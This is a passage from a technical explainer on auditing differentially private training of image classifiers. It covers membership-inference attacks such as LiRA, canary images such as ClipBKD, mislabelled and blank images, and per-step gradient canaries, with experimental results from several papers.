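so TPR = FPR + 1/|D|. No attacker can do better, which gives the paper's bound TPR ≤ FPR + 1/|D|. With 50,000 records and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the pooled TPR is at most 0.102%. Direct conversion at δ = 10⁻⁵ turns that into an epsilon of about 0.01, an excellent score. For x̂ alone, no finite epsilon holds at any δ below 1. Adding records that the mechanism ignores improves the pooled score further and does nothing for x̂.

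### The same gap on CIFAR-10

No one would deploy this mechanism, so the practical question is how unevenly real networks leak. Aerni and colleagues measured this with 20,000 CIFAR-10 models trained without privacy protection. Each model was trained on a random half of the 50,000 training images, so each image was used to train about 10,000 models. They used 64 models as LiRA's shadow models, attacked the other 19,936, and summarised the same attack scores in two ways.

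For the pooled figure, they set one threshold per model at a false positive rate of 0.1% over all images and averaged the resulting TPRs over the models, which gave about 4%. For the per-image figures, they set a separate threshold for each image at a false positive rate of 0.1% over the models that hadn't trained on it. The most exposed image had a TPR of 99.9%. Chance tends to inflate the highest of 50,000 estimates, but with about 10,000 models trained on each image and 10,000 trained without it, chance cannot explain a difference this large.

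The most exposed images were mislabelled, ambiguous or atypical, such as people labelled "truck" or a boat on land. There were few of them. The pooled TPR for the 500 most exposed images, 1% of the dataset, was already down to 63%.

The definition of differential privacy also keeps the rest of the dataset fixed, but the other images varied between these models. The inequality still holds after averaging over those images, as before, so per-image rates of this kind give valid lower bounds on epsilon. These bounds are generally weaker than those an auditor would get by keeping the other images fixed.

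### Canaries in place of the most exposed image

Few auditors can train 20,000 models, especially with defences that slow training down. Aerni and colleagues therefore suggest inserting 500 canaries, each about as exposed as the worst real image, and pooling the attack's guesses over those canaries alone. They train 64 models, each on a random half of the canaries and all 49,500 remaining images, and attack each model using the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half of them about canaries the model was not trained on, so a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to 16 false positives.

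Pooling is less harmful here because the canaries are chosen to have similar exposure. They also have to be independent, since 500 images of boats on land would teach the model that boats can be on land, and none of them would stand out. Randomly mislabelled images avoid this problem because the model cannot learn a rule from random labels. In the CIFAR-10 test, they gave nearly the same curve of true against false positives as the single most exposed image.

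The paper then re-tested five defences with no formal guarantee. It tuned each defence's privacy settings, where it had any, for the best privacy at a CIFAR-10 accuracy of at least 88%. It chose canaries to suit each defence and strengthened the attack where a defence's design weakened LiRA. It also ran the same test on DP-SGD, with so little noise that the proven epsilon was above 3,000 at 88% accuracy and above 10⁸ at 91%. Both TPR columns are at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

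| Training method | Test accuracy | TPR, ordinary images pooled, standard LiRA | TPR, canaries, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% |
| HAMP (randomises the confidences it outputs) | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps the training loss above a floor) | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% |
| SELENA (learns each image's label from models that never saw it) | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% |
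| Data-free distillation (learns from synthetic images) | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% |
| Self-supervised features, SimCLR | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% |
| Self-supervised features, MoCo | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 91.8% | 4.8% | 63.2% |

The ranking of the defences also changed. Data-free distillation had the lowest pooled rate of the five but the second-highest canary rate. The two TPR columns differ in both the targets and the attack, but RelaxLoss, SELENA and data-free distillation were attacked with plain LiRA in both columns, so the change of target accounts for their whole increase.

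DP-SGD leaked far less than the other defences at similar accuracy, even though its proven epsilon was too large to give a meaningful guarantee. That advantage disappeared when DP-SGD reached 91.8% accuracy. The attack's TPR of 9.5% at a false positive rate of 0.1% converts to an epsilon of about 4.6, before any correction for chance, while the proven value is above 10⁸. The attacker saw only the finished model, and according to the paper no known attack on such models beats LiRA, so the true leakage could be higher than the table suggests.

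SELENA shows how much the choice of canary can depend on the defence. Its designers proved that the ensemble at its core leaks nothing about an image if the attacker queries it on that image alone. Mislabelled canaries gave a TPR of only 13.8%, but adding a correctly labelled copy of each mislabelled image to the pool of canaries raised it to 52.7%. This happened because models trained on the mislabelled images reproduced the wrong labels when SELENA used them to classify the copies.

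### Later evidence

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) audited classifiers on seven clinical datasets, five of them image datasets. For each dataset, they trained 200 models on random halves of the patients and calculated a separate attack AUC for every record. This AUC is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model that wasn't, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection. Pooled over all records, the attacks did little better than chance, but a small group of patients had AUCs close to 1.

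That group grew with the size of the network. On a set of skin photographs, no patient reached an AUC of 0.95 with the smallest network, while about one in ten did with a large pre-trained one. Training with DP-SGD lowered the AUCs. At an epsilon of 1, some patients still exceeded the limit implied by the guarantee. This was expected, because the guarantee covers one record and many patients contributed several.

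An AUC of 0.95 is a weaker result than the 99.9% TPR on CIFAR-10. If the two score distributions are bell curves of equal width, it corresponds to means 2.3 standard deviations apart and a TPR of about 22% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The medical study supports the finding that averages hide exposed individuals, but its most exposed patients may be less exposed than the worst CIFAR-10 image.

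Jälkö and colleagues agree that averages hide vulnerable individuals, but argue that the usual way of training shadow models inflates the estimates. Auditors draw every training set from the same fixed pool, typically taking half of it, so the sets overlap and the models vary less than they would if each had fresh data from the wider population. Under sampling theory, the variance that comes from the data is multiplied by 1 − N/N₊, where N is the training set size and N₊ the pool size. With half the pool, this factor is 0.5, and the gap between the two bell curves looks up to 1.41 times as wide as it should. In their experiments with a fine-tuned image classifier on pathology slides, the uncorrected average AUC was too high, and the error grew as the training sets took up a larger share of the pool.

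Aerni and colleagues used random halves of a fixed pool for their CIFAR-10 measurement, so the objection applies to it. A rough calculation suggests that the main finding still holds. Assuming bell curves of equal width, a TPR of 99.9% at a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to a gap of 6.2 standard deviations. Dividing that gap by 1.41 gives 4.4, which lowers the TPR to about 90% at the same false positive rate.

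Whether the estimates are inflated depends on the attacker. An outsider who doesn't know which other images are in the training set faces all the variation that Jälkö and colleagues want to restore. The definition of differential privacy assumes an attacker who knows every other example, so even the fixed pool adds too much variation for an audit of epsilon.

### The privacy onion

If a few images account for most of the risk, a trainer might delete them. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) tried this on CIFAR-10 in *The Privacy Onion Effect*. They trained 200,000 networks on random halves of the data, without differential privacy, and ranked all 50,000 images by how often LiRA correctly classified them as members or non-members. They then deleted the 5,000 highest-ranked images, trained new networks on random halves of the rest and repeated the attack.

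At a pooled false positive rate of 0.01%, the TPR was 1.5% on the full dataset and 0.1% on the 45,000 less exposed images. Deleting the 5,000 most exposed images should therefore have reduced the TPR to 0.1%, but it was 0.6% because images that had been safe became exposed after the deletion.

The authors ruled out several simpler explanations:

- **Noise in the ranking.** Two independent sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images.
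- **A smaller dataset.** Deleting 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, left the attack's success almost unchanged.
- **Spare capacity.** A network that no longer has to memorise the outliers might memorise other images instead. But when the authors filled the gap with 5,000 randomly labelled images from another dataset, the remaining images were no safer.
- **Duplicates.** The effect persisted after they removed 5,275 near-identical images.

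They found that a few similar images protect each newly exposed one. They took ten images without duplicates whose exposure rose most after the deletion. Deleting all 5,000 images raised LiRA's average accuracy on these ten from 71% to 90%. Deleting only the 25 most influential images for each target raised it to about 82%, more than half of the full effect. The same procedure on ten random images raised the accuracy by only 4 points. In the Mahalanobis account, a target stands out more when the data around it varies less. The results are compatible with that account if the 25 images supply much of the variation in the direction where the target is unusual.

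A list of "the vulnerable images" therefore describes one dataset and one way of training, and it can go out of date when either changes. Carlini and colleagues point out that people whose images an audit shows to be exposed are the most likely to ask for deletion, and each deletion can expose someone the same audit had found safe. An attacker could also request the deletion of chosen images to expose a particular person. A proven epsilon still applies after such withdrawals because it holds for every dataset, but an audit has to be repeated. An auditor who keeps attacking the 500 images that ranked highest on the old dataset may miss those now most exposed.

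## Images chosen or crafted to be detected

An auditor who can add an image to the training set can craft one that is easy to detect, so they don't have to search the dataset for its most exposed member. Jagielski and colleagues introduced this approach to auditing DP-SGD in 2020, borrowing it from data poisoning, in which an attacker adds examples to the training data to change how the finished model behaves. If a few added images change the model noticeably, anyone who inspects the model can tell whether they were in the training set. Differential privacy limits how noticeable the change can be, so a successful poisoning attack gives a lower bound on epsilon.

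### Why ordinary backdoor images fail

The usual way to poison an image classifier is a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern to a few training images and gives them a chosen label, so that the trained model tends to predict that label for images with the pattern. Jagielski and colleagues used a white 5 × 5 pixel square in the top left corner.

Backdoors were nearly useless for auditing DP-SGD. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothing, the audited epsilon was at most 0.11 even when the trainer clipped gradients but added no noise. Training without noise has no finite proven epsilon, so the attack detected almost none of the possible leakage.

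Logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier, shows why. The gradient for an image x with label y is

ℓ′(w·x + b, y) · x,

where w and b are the model's parameters and ℓ′ measures how wrong the model is about the label. It is close to 0 when the model confidently predicts y and close to 1 in size when the model is confidently wrong. Backdoor attacks make ℓ′ large, and without clipping, doubling it halves the number of poisoned images the attacker needs. With clipping, a gradient three times longer than C and one thirty times longer both shrink to length C. The attacker can then only gain by choosing a better direction, but a photograph with a small square in the corner has a gradient much like that of the same photograph without it. Its effect disappears in the ordinary variation between training runs.

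### How ClipBKD builds an image

Jagielski and colleagues' alternative, a clipping-aware backdoor called ClipBKD, chooses the image for the direction of its gradient:

1. The auditor puts the training images in the rows of a matrix and computes its singular value decomposition. This gives a set of perpendicular directions in pixel space, each with a singular value that measures how far the images extend along it.
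2. The auditor takes the direction with the smallest singular value and scales it to the length of a typical training image. This is the canary image x_p.
3. The auditor runs an already trained model on x_p and gives the canary the label that this model considers least likely, which makes the gradient long.
4. The auditor replaces k random training images with k copies of the canary.
5. The auditor trains many models on each version of the dataset. For each model, they compare the output for the canary's label on x_p with the same output on an all-zero image, and guess "present" if the difference exceeds a threshold.

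The second step makes the canary's gradient easy to tell apart from the others. Ideally, the dot product between the canary's gradient and an ordinary gradient would vary as little as possible across the dataset, but it depends on the current model, which changes at every step. Since ℓ′ is at most 1 in size, the mean square of these dot products can't exceed the mean square of x_p·x, which depends only on pixels. The direction with the smallest singular value minimises that quantity among all images of the same length. (The paper states the bound for variances, which is only safe if the pixel data are centred on zero.)

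Azize and Basu later proposed choosing canaries by the Mahalanobis distance of their gradients. For a canary at a fixed distance from the centre of the data, the Mahalanobis distance is greatest along the direction of least variance. ClipBKD also favours the direction of least variance, but in pixel space.

In an appendix, Jagielski and colleagues analyse a version of the attack on ridge regression, a linear model, with Gaussian noise added once, to the finished parameters. The epsilon the attack can certify is proportional to λ/(1 + λ + σ_d), where λ is the regularisation strength and σ_d measures how far the data spread in their narrowest direction. With λ = 1, raising σ_d from 0 to 10 cuts the certified value by a factor of six. They suggest that datasets with a similar spread in every direction may therefore be less vulnerable.

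The auditors had to change the method for CIFAR-10, where they used DP-SGD to train only a small classifier on top of a network that they had pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The classifier's inputs were that network's features instead of pixels, and there may be no image that produces exactly the features an auditor wants. They therefore adjusted an image's pixels over 10,000 optimisation steps until its features were large along low-variance directions and small along high-variance ones.

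### Why copies require dividing by k

Differential privacy limits the effect of one example, so an auditor who inserts k copies has to convert the result. Imagine a chain of datasets with 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k copies. Each link changes one example and can multiply the probability of an event by at most e^ε, so the whole chain can multiply it by at most e^(kε). If the auditor guesses "present" with probability p₁ when the copies are there and p₀ when they are not, then at δ = 0

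ε ≥ ln(p₁/p₀) / k.

Copies can still help when the noise is strong. Suppose one copy separates the two bell curves of scores by 0.1 standard deviations and eight copies separate them by 0.8. The auditor trains 500 models per side, uses 99% confidence and puts the threshold halfway between the curves. With one copy, both error rates are 48%, which is too close to chance to certify anything. With eight copies, they are 34%, so the corrected bound is about 0.40 for the group and 0.05 for one example. With weak noise, copies make the audit worse, because dividing by eight lowers the highest value it can certify with 500 models per side from 4.54 to 0.57.

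Dividing the epsilon for k copies of an image by k is exact only at δ = 0. Otherwise, δ grows to δ·(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) for k copies, which is about 0.017 for eight copies at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, and Jagielski and colleagues solve the full inequality for ε numerically. An epsilon computed for a group at the original δ cannot be divided by k, and Modi and colleagues warn against doing so. Large groups of different images may not gain much. When Modi and colleagues tested for 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images together, the group's audited epsilon was 3.54, about 7.5 times the 0.47 for a single mislabelled image.

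### What ClipBKD found in 2020

Jagielski and colleagues used small problems so that they could train thousands of models. They reduced Fashion-MNIST to T-shirts and trousers (6,000 training images) and CIFAR-10 to aeroplanes and cars (10,000), and also used Purchase-100, a set of shopping records. On each dataset they trained a logistic regression model and a two-layer network with 32 hidden units. For each setting, they chose the threshold on 500 models per side and estimated epsilon on another 500 per side, because reusing the same models can inflate the estimate. They tried 1, 2, 4 and 8 copies and reported the best result. Each of the four results has 99% confidence, so the best of them has a guaranteed confidence of only about 96%.

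Audits with ClipBKD gave epsilon values 2.5 to 1,500 times as high as audits using membership inference on ordinary examples. For a two-layer network trained on Purchase-100 with a proven epsilon of 4, ClipBKD gave 0.46 and membership inference gave 0.04. On Fashion-MNIST, ClipBKD's values were on average 3.84 times as high as the standard backdoor's. On CIFAR-10, the standard backdoor never gave a value above zero.

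The 1,500-fold ratio reflects both the weakness of the older attack and the strength of the new image. The membership inference baseline guessed that every example with a loss below the average training loss was a member, and it pooled the guesses over the dataset. An epsilon of 0.04 means that 51% of its guesses were right, and dividing by a number that close to zero gives a very large ratio. The baseline also lacked the per-example calibration that LiRA later introduced. Because the experiment changed both the target and the attack, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

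The epsilon audited with ClipBKD was still below the proven epsilon, usually by a factor of less than 12.3 and at best by a factor of 6.6. The random starting parameters caused part of this gap. The table shows the audited epsilon for the two-layer network on Fashion-MNIST with C = 1. Each column uses a different amount of variation in the starting parameters between runs, relative to the usual amount.

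| Proven epsilon | Same start every time | Half the usual variation | Usual variation | Twice the usual variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| No noise | 4.54 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Training from different initial weights produces different final models, and this variation hides the canary's effect in the same way as noise does. The privacy proof doesn't account for this extra protection because it holds for any fixed initialization. With no noise and fixed initial weights, the attack made no errors and reached the 4.54 ceiling, so the image was easy to detect.

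When the starting point was random, a smaller clipping length C usually gave a lower audited epsilon, although the proven epsilon does not depend on C. A likely reason is that the canary's contribution and the added noise both grow with C while the variation in starting points does not, so that variation matters less when C is larger. Pradhan and colleagues found the opposite for their optimised images, whose gradients were too short to benefit from a larger C.

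*A General Framework for Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Lu, Munoz and colleagues, 2022) used ClipBKD as a baseline for every kind of model because it doesn't depend on the model's internals. On DP-SGD, an attack that changes an image's pixels to mislead the classifier did about as well as ClipBKD. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) extended ClipBKD from one direction to several by drawing different canaries from the low-variance singular vectors.

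### Four image canaries from 2023

Nasr and colleagues compared four kinds of image in their 2023 audits:

- **Mislabelled:** a random test image with a random wrong label.
- **Blank:** an image with every pixel set to zero.
- **Adversarial:** a test image whose pixels the auditor changes in small steps to make the classifier get it wrong.
- **Crafted:** an image whose gradient is nearly at right angles to the average gradient of ordinary images.

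To craft an image, the auditor first estimates the average gradient ḡ from separate images, for the network's current parameters θ. Starting from a random image x with label y, the auditor then computes

|cos(∇ℓ(θ; x, y), ḡ)|,

which is 1 if the two gradients lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. Gradient descent on the pixels moves this value towards zero.

When the canary's gradient is at a right angle to ordinary gradients, they add less to the dot product that scores each training step. If ordinary clipped gradients have mean m·C and standard deviation s·C along the canary's direction, and each batch contains about B randomly drawn images, then the ordinary images' total varies between batches with a standard deviation of about C·√(B(m² + s²)). The mean contributes because the number of images in a batch is random. For example, with σ = 10, B = 4,096 and s = 0, a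 mean of m = 0.1 lowers the canary's μ for one step from 0.100 to 0.084. Crafting brings m close to zero but does not directly reduce s. ClipBKD minimizes the mean square, which depends on both the mean and the standard deviation, but only for pixels.

With every-step access on CIFAR-10, the crafted image gave clearly higher audited values than the other three. Nasr and colleagues could not easily use it or their adversarial images with final-model access, where the auditor must fix the image before training starts and doesn't know the parameters that the network will pass through. Their final-model audits therefore used only blank and mislabelled images, which need no knowledge of the network.

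Those audits used 1,000 models trained with the canary and 1,000 trained without it, at a proven epsilon of 8, and scored each model by its confidence in the canary's label, rescaled as in LiRA. The highest audited epsilon was about 1.6, on CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier with many channels per layer. A smaller convolutional network (ConvNet) and a network for purchase records gave much lower values. On a dataset of random pixels with random labels, the audit detected no leakage. The 1.6 relies on the shape of the proven trade-off curve and on a Bayesian interval in place of the Clopper–Pearson bound, so it is less certain than a directly converted value. The audits could not show how much of the gap between the audited and proven epsilon came from the attacker's limited access and how much from the random sampling of batches.

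In the same kind of audit on models trained with clipping but no noise, blank and mislabelled images were again the strongest canaries. The audited epsilon was 23.4 at C = 0.1, 26.8 at C = 1 and 41.0 at C = 10, the last of which is close to the method's maximum of 44.0 for that number of models. These figures are extrapolated from a Gaussian curve, because direct conversion could not exceed 5.6 with 1,000 models per side. They still show that an image can be almost perfectly detectable despite clipping, so the 0.11 from the 2020 backdoor was due to a poor choice of image and a weak test.

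### Why the first 250 steps gave the highest value

With access to every training step, image canaries gave almost tight audits of the Wide ResNet for proven epsilons below 10. Nasr and colleagues used only the first 250 of the 2,500 steps for these results because those steps gave a higher audited epsilon than the whole run.

An audit that uses every step can give a lower leakage estimate than one that uses only the first tenth, although a complete run cannot leak less than its first tenth. The audit treats each step as a separate observation, pools the observations to estimate the leakage of a typical step, and then calculates the total leakage of 2,500 such steps. If a canary becomes harder to detect as training goes on, including the later steps lowers the estimate for a typical step. Using only the early steps assumes that the later ones leak just as much.

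Suppose a canary's clipped gradient has length C for 250 steps and C/5 for the other 2,250. If the canary is in every batch and the attacker can subtract the other gradients, the run has μ = √(250 + 2,250 · 0.04)/σ, or 18.4/σ. Extrapolating from the first 250 steps overstates this as √2,500/σ = 50/σ. Pooling all the steps understates it as roughly 14/σ, because the average length is 0.28·C.

The almost tight results therefore show that, in an early step, an image can leak nearly as much as the proof allows. The evidence suggests that on CIFAR-10 one image usually could not leak this much throughout a whole run. Pradhan and colleagues also found that image canaries weakened late in training, and that their strength depended on the learning rate and the number of steps.

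Nasr and colleagues did not establish what caused the decline. They did not see it on the dataset of random pixels and labels. This is consistent with gradients shrinking as the network learns, since random labels contain no pattern to learn. Their audits also became very loose with fewer than 100 steps, because so few observations leave a wide confidence interval.

### Why the network's architecture and accuracy matter

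An auditor who uses an image depends on the network to turn it into a distinctive gradient. For a classifier, the gradient starts from an error vector: the predicted probabilities minus a vector with 1 for the given label and 0 for the others. Consider two networks with ten classes, each looking at a photograph of a dog:

| | Error vector length, label "dog" | Error vector length, label "ship" | Ratio |
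|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate network: 98% dog, 2% ship | 0.028 | 1.39 | 49 |
| Poor network: 40% dog, 10% ship, the rest spread evenly | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

The mislabelled image produces a far larger error than a typical image in the accurate network. It stands out less in the poor network, where ordinary images produce errors almost as large. Clipping reduces these differences for gradients longer than C, but it can't make the mislabelled image's gradient more unusual.

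A similar effect applies to the final loss. If the models trained without the canary all classify the image as a dog, their confidence in "ship" is consistently low, so even a moderate increase is easy to notice. If their predictions vary, the same increase could be chance. This would also explain the null result on random data, where every training image is as arbitrary as the canary.

Nasr and colleagues point to accuracy as a key difference between their final-model audits. The Wide ResNet classified more than 70% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly and the ConvNet fewer than 50%, although an appendix gives about 60% for the ConvNet. With access to every training step, however, audits of the Wide ResNet were almost tight on every dataset, including the random one, while audits of the ConvNet left a large gap on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on real images can't explain a tight audit on random data,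 so the architecture itself seems to matter. But the networks were also trained differently, the Wide ResNet with batches of 4,096 for 2,500 steps and the ConvNet with batches of 256 for 20,000 steps.

Modi and colleagues audited a Wide ResNet and a smaller convolutional network, using a blank canary and a proven epsilon of 10. Both networks reached about 71% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. With Gaussian formulas and thresholds chosen on separate models, the audited epsilon was between 0.52 and 0.77 for the Wide ResNet, depending on how many models were set aside, and zero for the smaller network each time. With direct conversion and no separate models, it was 0.67 for the Wide ResNet and 0.57 for the smaller network. At 200 models per side, these results are at best suggestive evidence that architecture affects the audited epsilon when accuracy is equal.

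### Which image to use

A ClipBKD canary produced the value of 2.93 in the CIFAR-10 comparison by Modi and colleagues. The table shows their results for all four kinds of image canary on a small convolutional network, at a proven epsilon of 10 with both statistical shortcuts. Where they ran the same canary in two experiments, the table gives both values.

| Canary | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
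| ClipBKD | 2.93 | 3.46 |
| Adversarial | 1.14 | 3.03 |
| Mislabelled | 0.47 and 0.73 | 2.45 and 2.50 |
| Blank | 0.46 | 2.45 and 3.71 |

ClipBKD's lead on CIFAR-10 is much larger than the difference between the two mislabelled results. On MNIST, the two blank results differ by more than the results for ClipBKD and the mislabelled image do, so the ranking there means little. Modi and colleagues also blended a blank image with a mislabelled one, and the audited value showed no clear trend as the proportions changed.

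Auditors often use blank and mislabelled images, largely because they are easy to make and require no information about the training run. A mislabelled image keeps a large gradient for much of training. A blank image resembles no other training image, so few other examples affect what the network predicts for it. Random wrong labels are also useful when an auditor inserts many canaries because, according to Aerni and colleagues, they barely affect the model's accuracy as long as the set of canaries is small.

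Both kinds can also fail:

- An all-zero input sends no signal through the weights of a fully connected network, whose hidden layers then respond only to their constant bias terms. Modi and colleagues consider such a canary impossible to audit and used a random vector for their purchase records.
- A mislabelled image is a poor test of a training stage that ignores labels. Aerni and colleagues call the systematic search for strong canaries for any given defence an open problem.
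- With every-step access, the auditor can do better by fitting the image to the current model, as the crafted images show.

A canary doesn't have to be artificial to be detectable. In another experiment, Modi and colleagues trained the network to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, after colouring 75% of even digits red, 75% of odd digits blue, and the rest the opposite colour. A canary from one of the two majority groups gave an audited epsilon of 0.043, and one from a minority group gave 1.145. The minority made up a quarter of its class, so an image need not be especially rare to be easier to detect. The size of the difference is uncertain because the comparison used one canary of each type and both statistical shortcuts.

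Recent audits still use the older images. *PLRV-O* (2025) used a single ClipBKD canary to check the guarantees of a new private training method on Fashion-MNIST and Purchase-100. Modi and colleagues (2026) used a blank image for their main comparison on image data and the other three kinds for further tests. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* that audits testing many canaries in one training run typically use random training images or mislabelled ones. They optimised the pixels instead and more than doubled the audited epsilon in some settings.

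Optimisation helps only if its objective matches what the audit measures. Modi and colleagues optimised a mislabelled image to evade a filter for images with unusually large gradients, but their objective also rewarded a low loss on the wrong label before training began. Even without the filter, the optimised image gave an audited epsilon of 1.96, compared with 2.45 for the starting image.

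## Canary gradients and access to every training step

The privacy proof for DP-SGD covers attackers who can do far more than insert an image. They can see the model after every step, set the canary's gradient and choose the rest of the dataset. In 2021, Nasr and colleagues gave an attacker these powers in six stages to measure how much each stage adds to the audited epsilon.

### From a random image to a chosen gradient

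Every stage uses the guessing game described earlier. Nasr and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and a fully connected one for the Purchase shopping records. They tried four noise levels for each experiment and kept the one that gave the highest audited epsilon, which can only raise the reported values.

The weakest attacker adds a random image from the data distribution and thresholds the finished model's loss on it. On CIFAR-10 at a proven epsilon of 4, this attack gave the 0.31 already described. On MNIST the attacker did no better than chance. One suggested explanation is that handwritten digits are so alike that adding one more barely changes the model.

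The next attacker trains shadow models with the trainer's own settings, then changes the pixels of a random image step by step to raise the shadow models' average loss on it. The test stays the same. The audited values rose on all three datasets, though a gap of about a factor of ten remained.

The third attacker uses the same crafted image but sees the model after every update. They compare either the average or the maximum of the canary's loss across these models with a threshold. The maximum worked better for proven epsilons up to 2 and the average for larger ones. The gain over using the final model alone was slight, which suggests that the final model leaks almost as much as the whole sequence.

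That conclusion now looks too strong. Averaging the loss over thousands of models produces a single number, which doesn't show how each update changed the parameters. With image canaries, the 2023 audits by Nasr and colleagues came much closer to the proven epsilon when they scored every update separately than when they used only the final model.

The fourth attacker can insert a different example at each step, which the proof allows because it treats every step separately. The attacker tests the model on one fixed query example that is never used for training. Before each step, the attacker searches for the training example that would most change the model's loss on the query. The search simulates one update on a candidate, measures the query's loss afterwards, and differentiates back through the update to improve the candidate. On Purchase at a proven epsilon of 2, the audited epsilon rose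 from 0.25 to 0.37.

The fifth attacker sets the canary's gradient directly. They use the early steps to find the 2n parameters that training changes least, then give the gradient alternating values of +C/√(2n) and −C/√(2n) on those parameters and zero elsewhere, so its length is C. After each later step, the attacker multiplies the change in each chosen parameter by the sign of its canary value, adds up the results, and checks whether the total is closer to the value expected from noise alone or from noise plus the canary's gradient. The canary shifts this total by √(2n)·C, and the noise in the total has standard deviation √(2n)·σC, so the ratio of the shift to the standard deviation is 1/σ for any n.

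An attacker could insert canary gradients and observe every training step in federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending in updates computed on their own devices. Audits with canary gradients consistently gave higher epsilon values than audits with images. At a proven epsilon of 1, the audited value was 0.3, and the gap widened as the proven epsilon grew.

### A dataset with nothing to learn

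The other examples still got in the way of the fifth attacker, because their gradients change from batch to batch and blur the mark. The sixth attacker removes them by choosing the whole dataset. They feed random inputs to the untrained network and use its own outputs as the labels. The network then makes no error on any example, so every gradient is zero. (This is exact if each label is the full list of predicted probabilities. With a single class as the label, a small error would remain.)

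The noise in the first update would change the network and spoil this match, so the attacker also sets the learning rate to zero. This is unrealistic for training, but the privacy proof holds for any dataset and any learning rate. With a learning rate of zero, the model never changes, so the attacker must look for the mark in the noisy gradient sums, which the proof also assumes the attacker can see.

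The gradient at each step contains only noise, plus a vector of length C when the trainer samples the canary. This is the mechanism that the proof analyses, and the network plays no real part in it. Proofs normally only have to allow for a worst-case dataset, but here one was built and used for training. At a proven epsilon of 4, the audited epsilon was 3.6.

A better proof could therefore lower the proven value only slightly, unless it assumes a weaker attacker. The paper concludes that new proofs will no longer keep improving the guarantee for the same training run. The result provides very little evidence about photographs, since the dataset contained none and the network learned nothing.

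### Does the malicious dataset matter?

Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the malicious dataset was "only marginally more effective" than a real one such as CIFAR-10. They inferred that assuming natural training data would not lead to much better proofs, and that forbidding attackers from choosing gradients was more promising. This fits poorly with their own finding that removing the other examples' gradients tightened the bound significantly. According to the 2023 paper, the gradient attack on CIFAR-10 had certified an epsilon below 1 when the proven value was 8.

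Nasr and colleagues ran the malicious-dataset attack 1,000,000 times and each of the others 1,000 times, and they converted error rates directly to epsilon. If the true epsilon is 4 and the trade-off curve is Gaussian, even the best possible attack with 1,000 models per side would typically certify an epsilon of only about 1.3 after the Clopper–Pearson correction. So the five weaker attackers could not have come near 3.6.

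Sample size explains only part of the gap. At a true epsilon of 8, the same calculation gives about 2.6, but the gradient attack certified less than 1. The 2021 experiments therefore can't show how much the malicious dataset contributed. The closing remark was nearly correct for gradient canaries, but the evidence came two years later.

### One coordinate and one score per step

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues set out to get a tight audit on ordinary data with far fewer training runs. They trained a Wide ResNet on the normal CIFAR-10 training set, with a test accuracy of 79% at a proven epsilon of 8. Their canary was the gradient described earlier, with the whole length C in one coordinate. Each training step of the audit goes as follows:

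1. The trainer draws two batches independently from the training set.
2. The trainer clips and sums the gradients of each batch and adds fresh noise to each sum.
3. The trainer adds the canary gradient to one of the two sums.
4. The auditor takes the dot product of each noisy sum with the canary, which gives one score with the canary and one without.
5. The trainer updates the model with the sum that doesn't contain the canary, so the canary does not disturb training.

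The scores, divided by C², follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and a mean of 0 without the canary or 1 with it. Guessing whether the canary was present at a given step therefore means distinguishing two Gaussians whose means are μ = 1/σ standard deviations apart. In 2021, each trained model produced one guess, whereas this audit produces 2,500 scores with the canary and 2,500 without it from 2,500 training steps. The audit roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

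The other images add little to the scores in a typical coordinate, even without the malicious dataset to remove their interference. In a network with a million parameters, a clipped gradient of length C has a typical entry of about C/1,000. A batch of 4,096 such gradients adds a variance of about 0.004 to the rescaled score, compared with 9 from the noise at σ = 3. Spreading the canary evenly over all parameters or pointing it in a random direction worked almost as well as putting it in a single coordinate, and choosing a new coordinate at each step made little difference.

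The scores measure one step, so the auditor must still calculate the leakage of the whole run. Suppose σ = 3, with 2,500 steps and batches of about 4,096 images from 50,000 (q = 0.082). The two bell curves are a third of a standard deviation apart. With a threshold halfway between them, the auditor is wrong 43.4% of the time on each side. The Clopper–Pearson correction raises this to 45.4%, and the Gaussian formula then gives a μ of at least 0.233 per step, compared with the true 0.333. This shows that σ is at most 4.3.

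A common approximation for the whole run is

μ ≈ q · √(T · (e^(1/σ²) − 1)).

The approximation gives μ = 1.40 (epsilon 6.5) for σ = 3 and μ = 0.97 (epsilon 4.2) for σ = 4.3. Even a perfect canary would leave a gap of about a third between the certified and theoretical epsilon, only because the sample is limited to 2,500 scores per side. With 10,000 scores per side, the certified epsilon for σ = 3 would be 5.3. Nasr and colleagues composed the steps numerically instead, because the approximation can understate the privacy loss.

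The table shows their audited values at a proven epsilon of 8. The "random" column is for the dataset of random pixels and labels described earlier. The Bayesian intervals are narrower than the Clopper–Pearson ones, but it is less clear that they give valid lower bounds.

| Method | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | CIFAR-10, ConvNet | Purchase | Random, Wide ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism's own trade-off curve, Clopper–Pearson | 5.80 | 6.12 | 6.40 | 7.14 |
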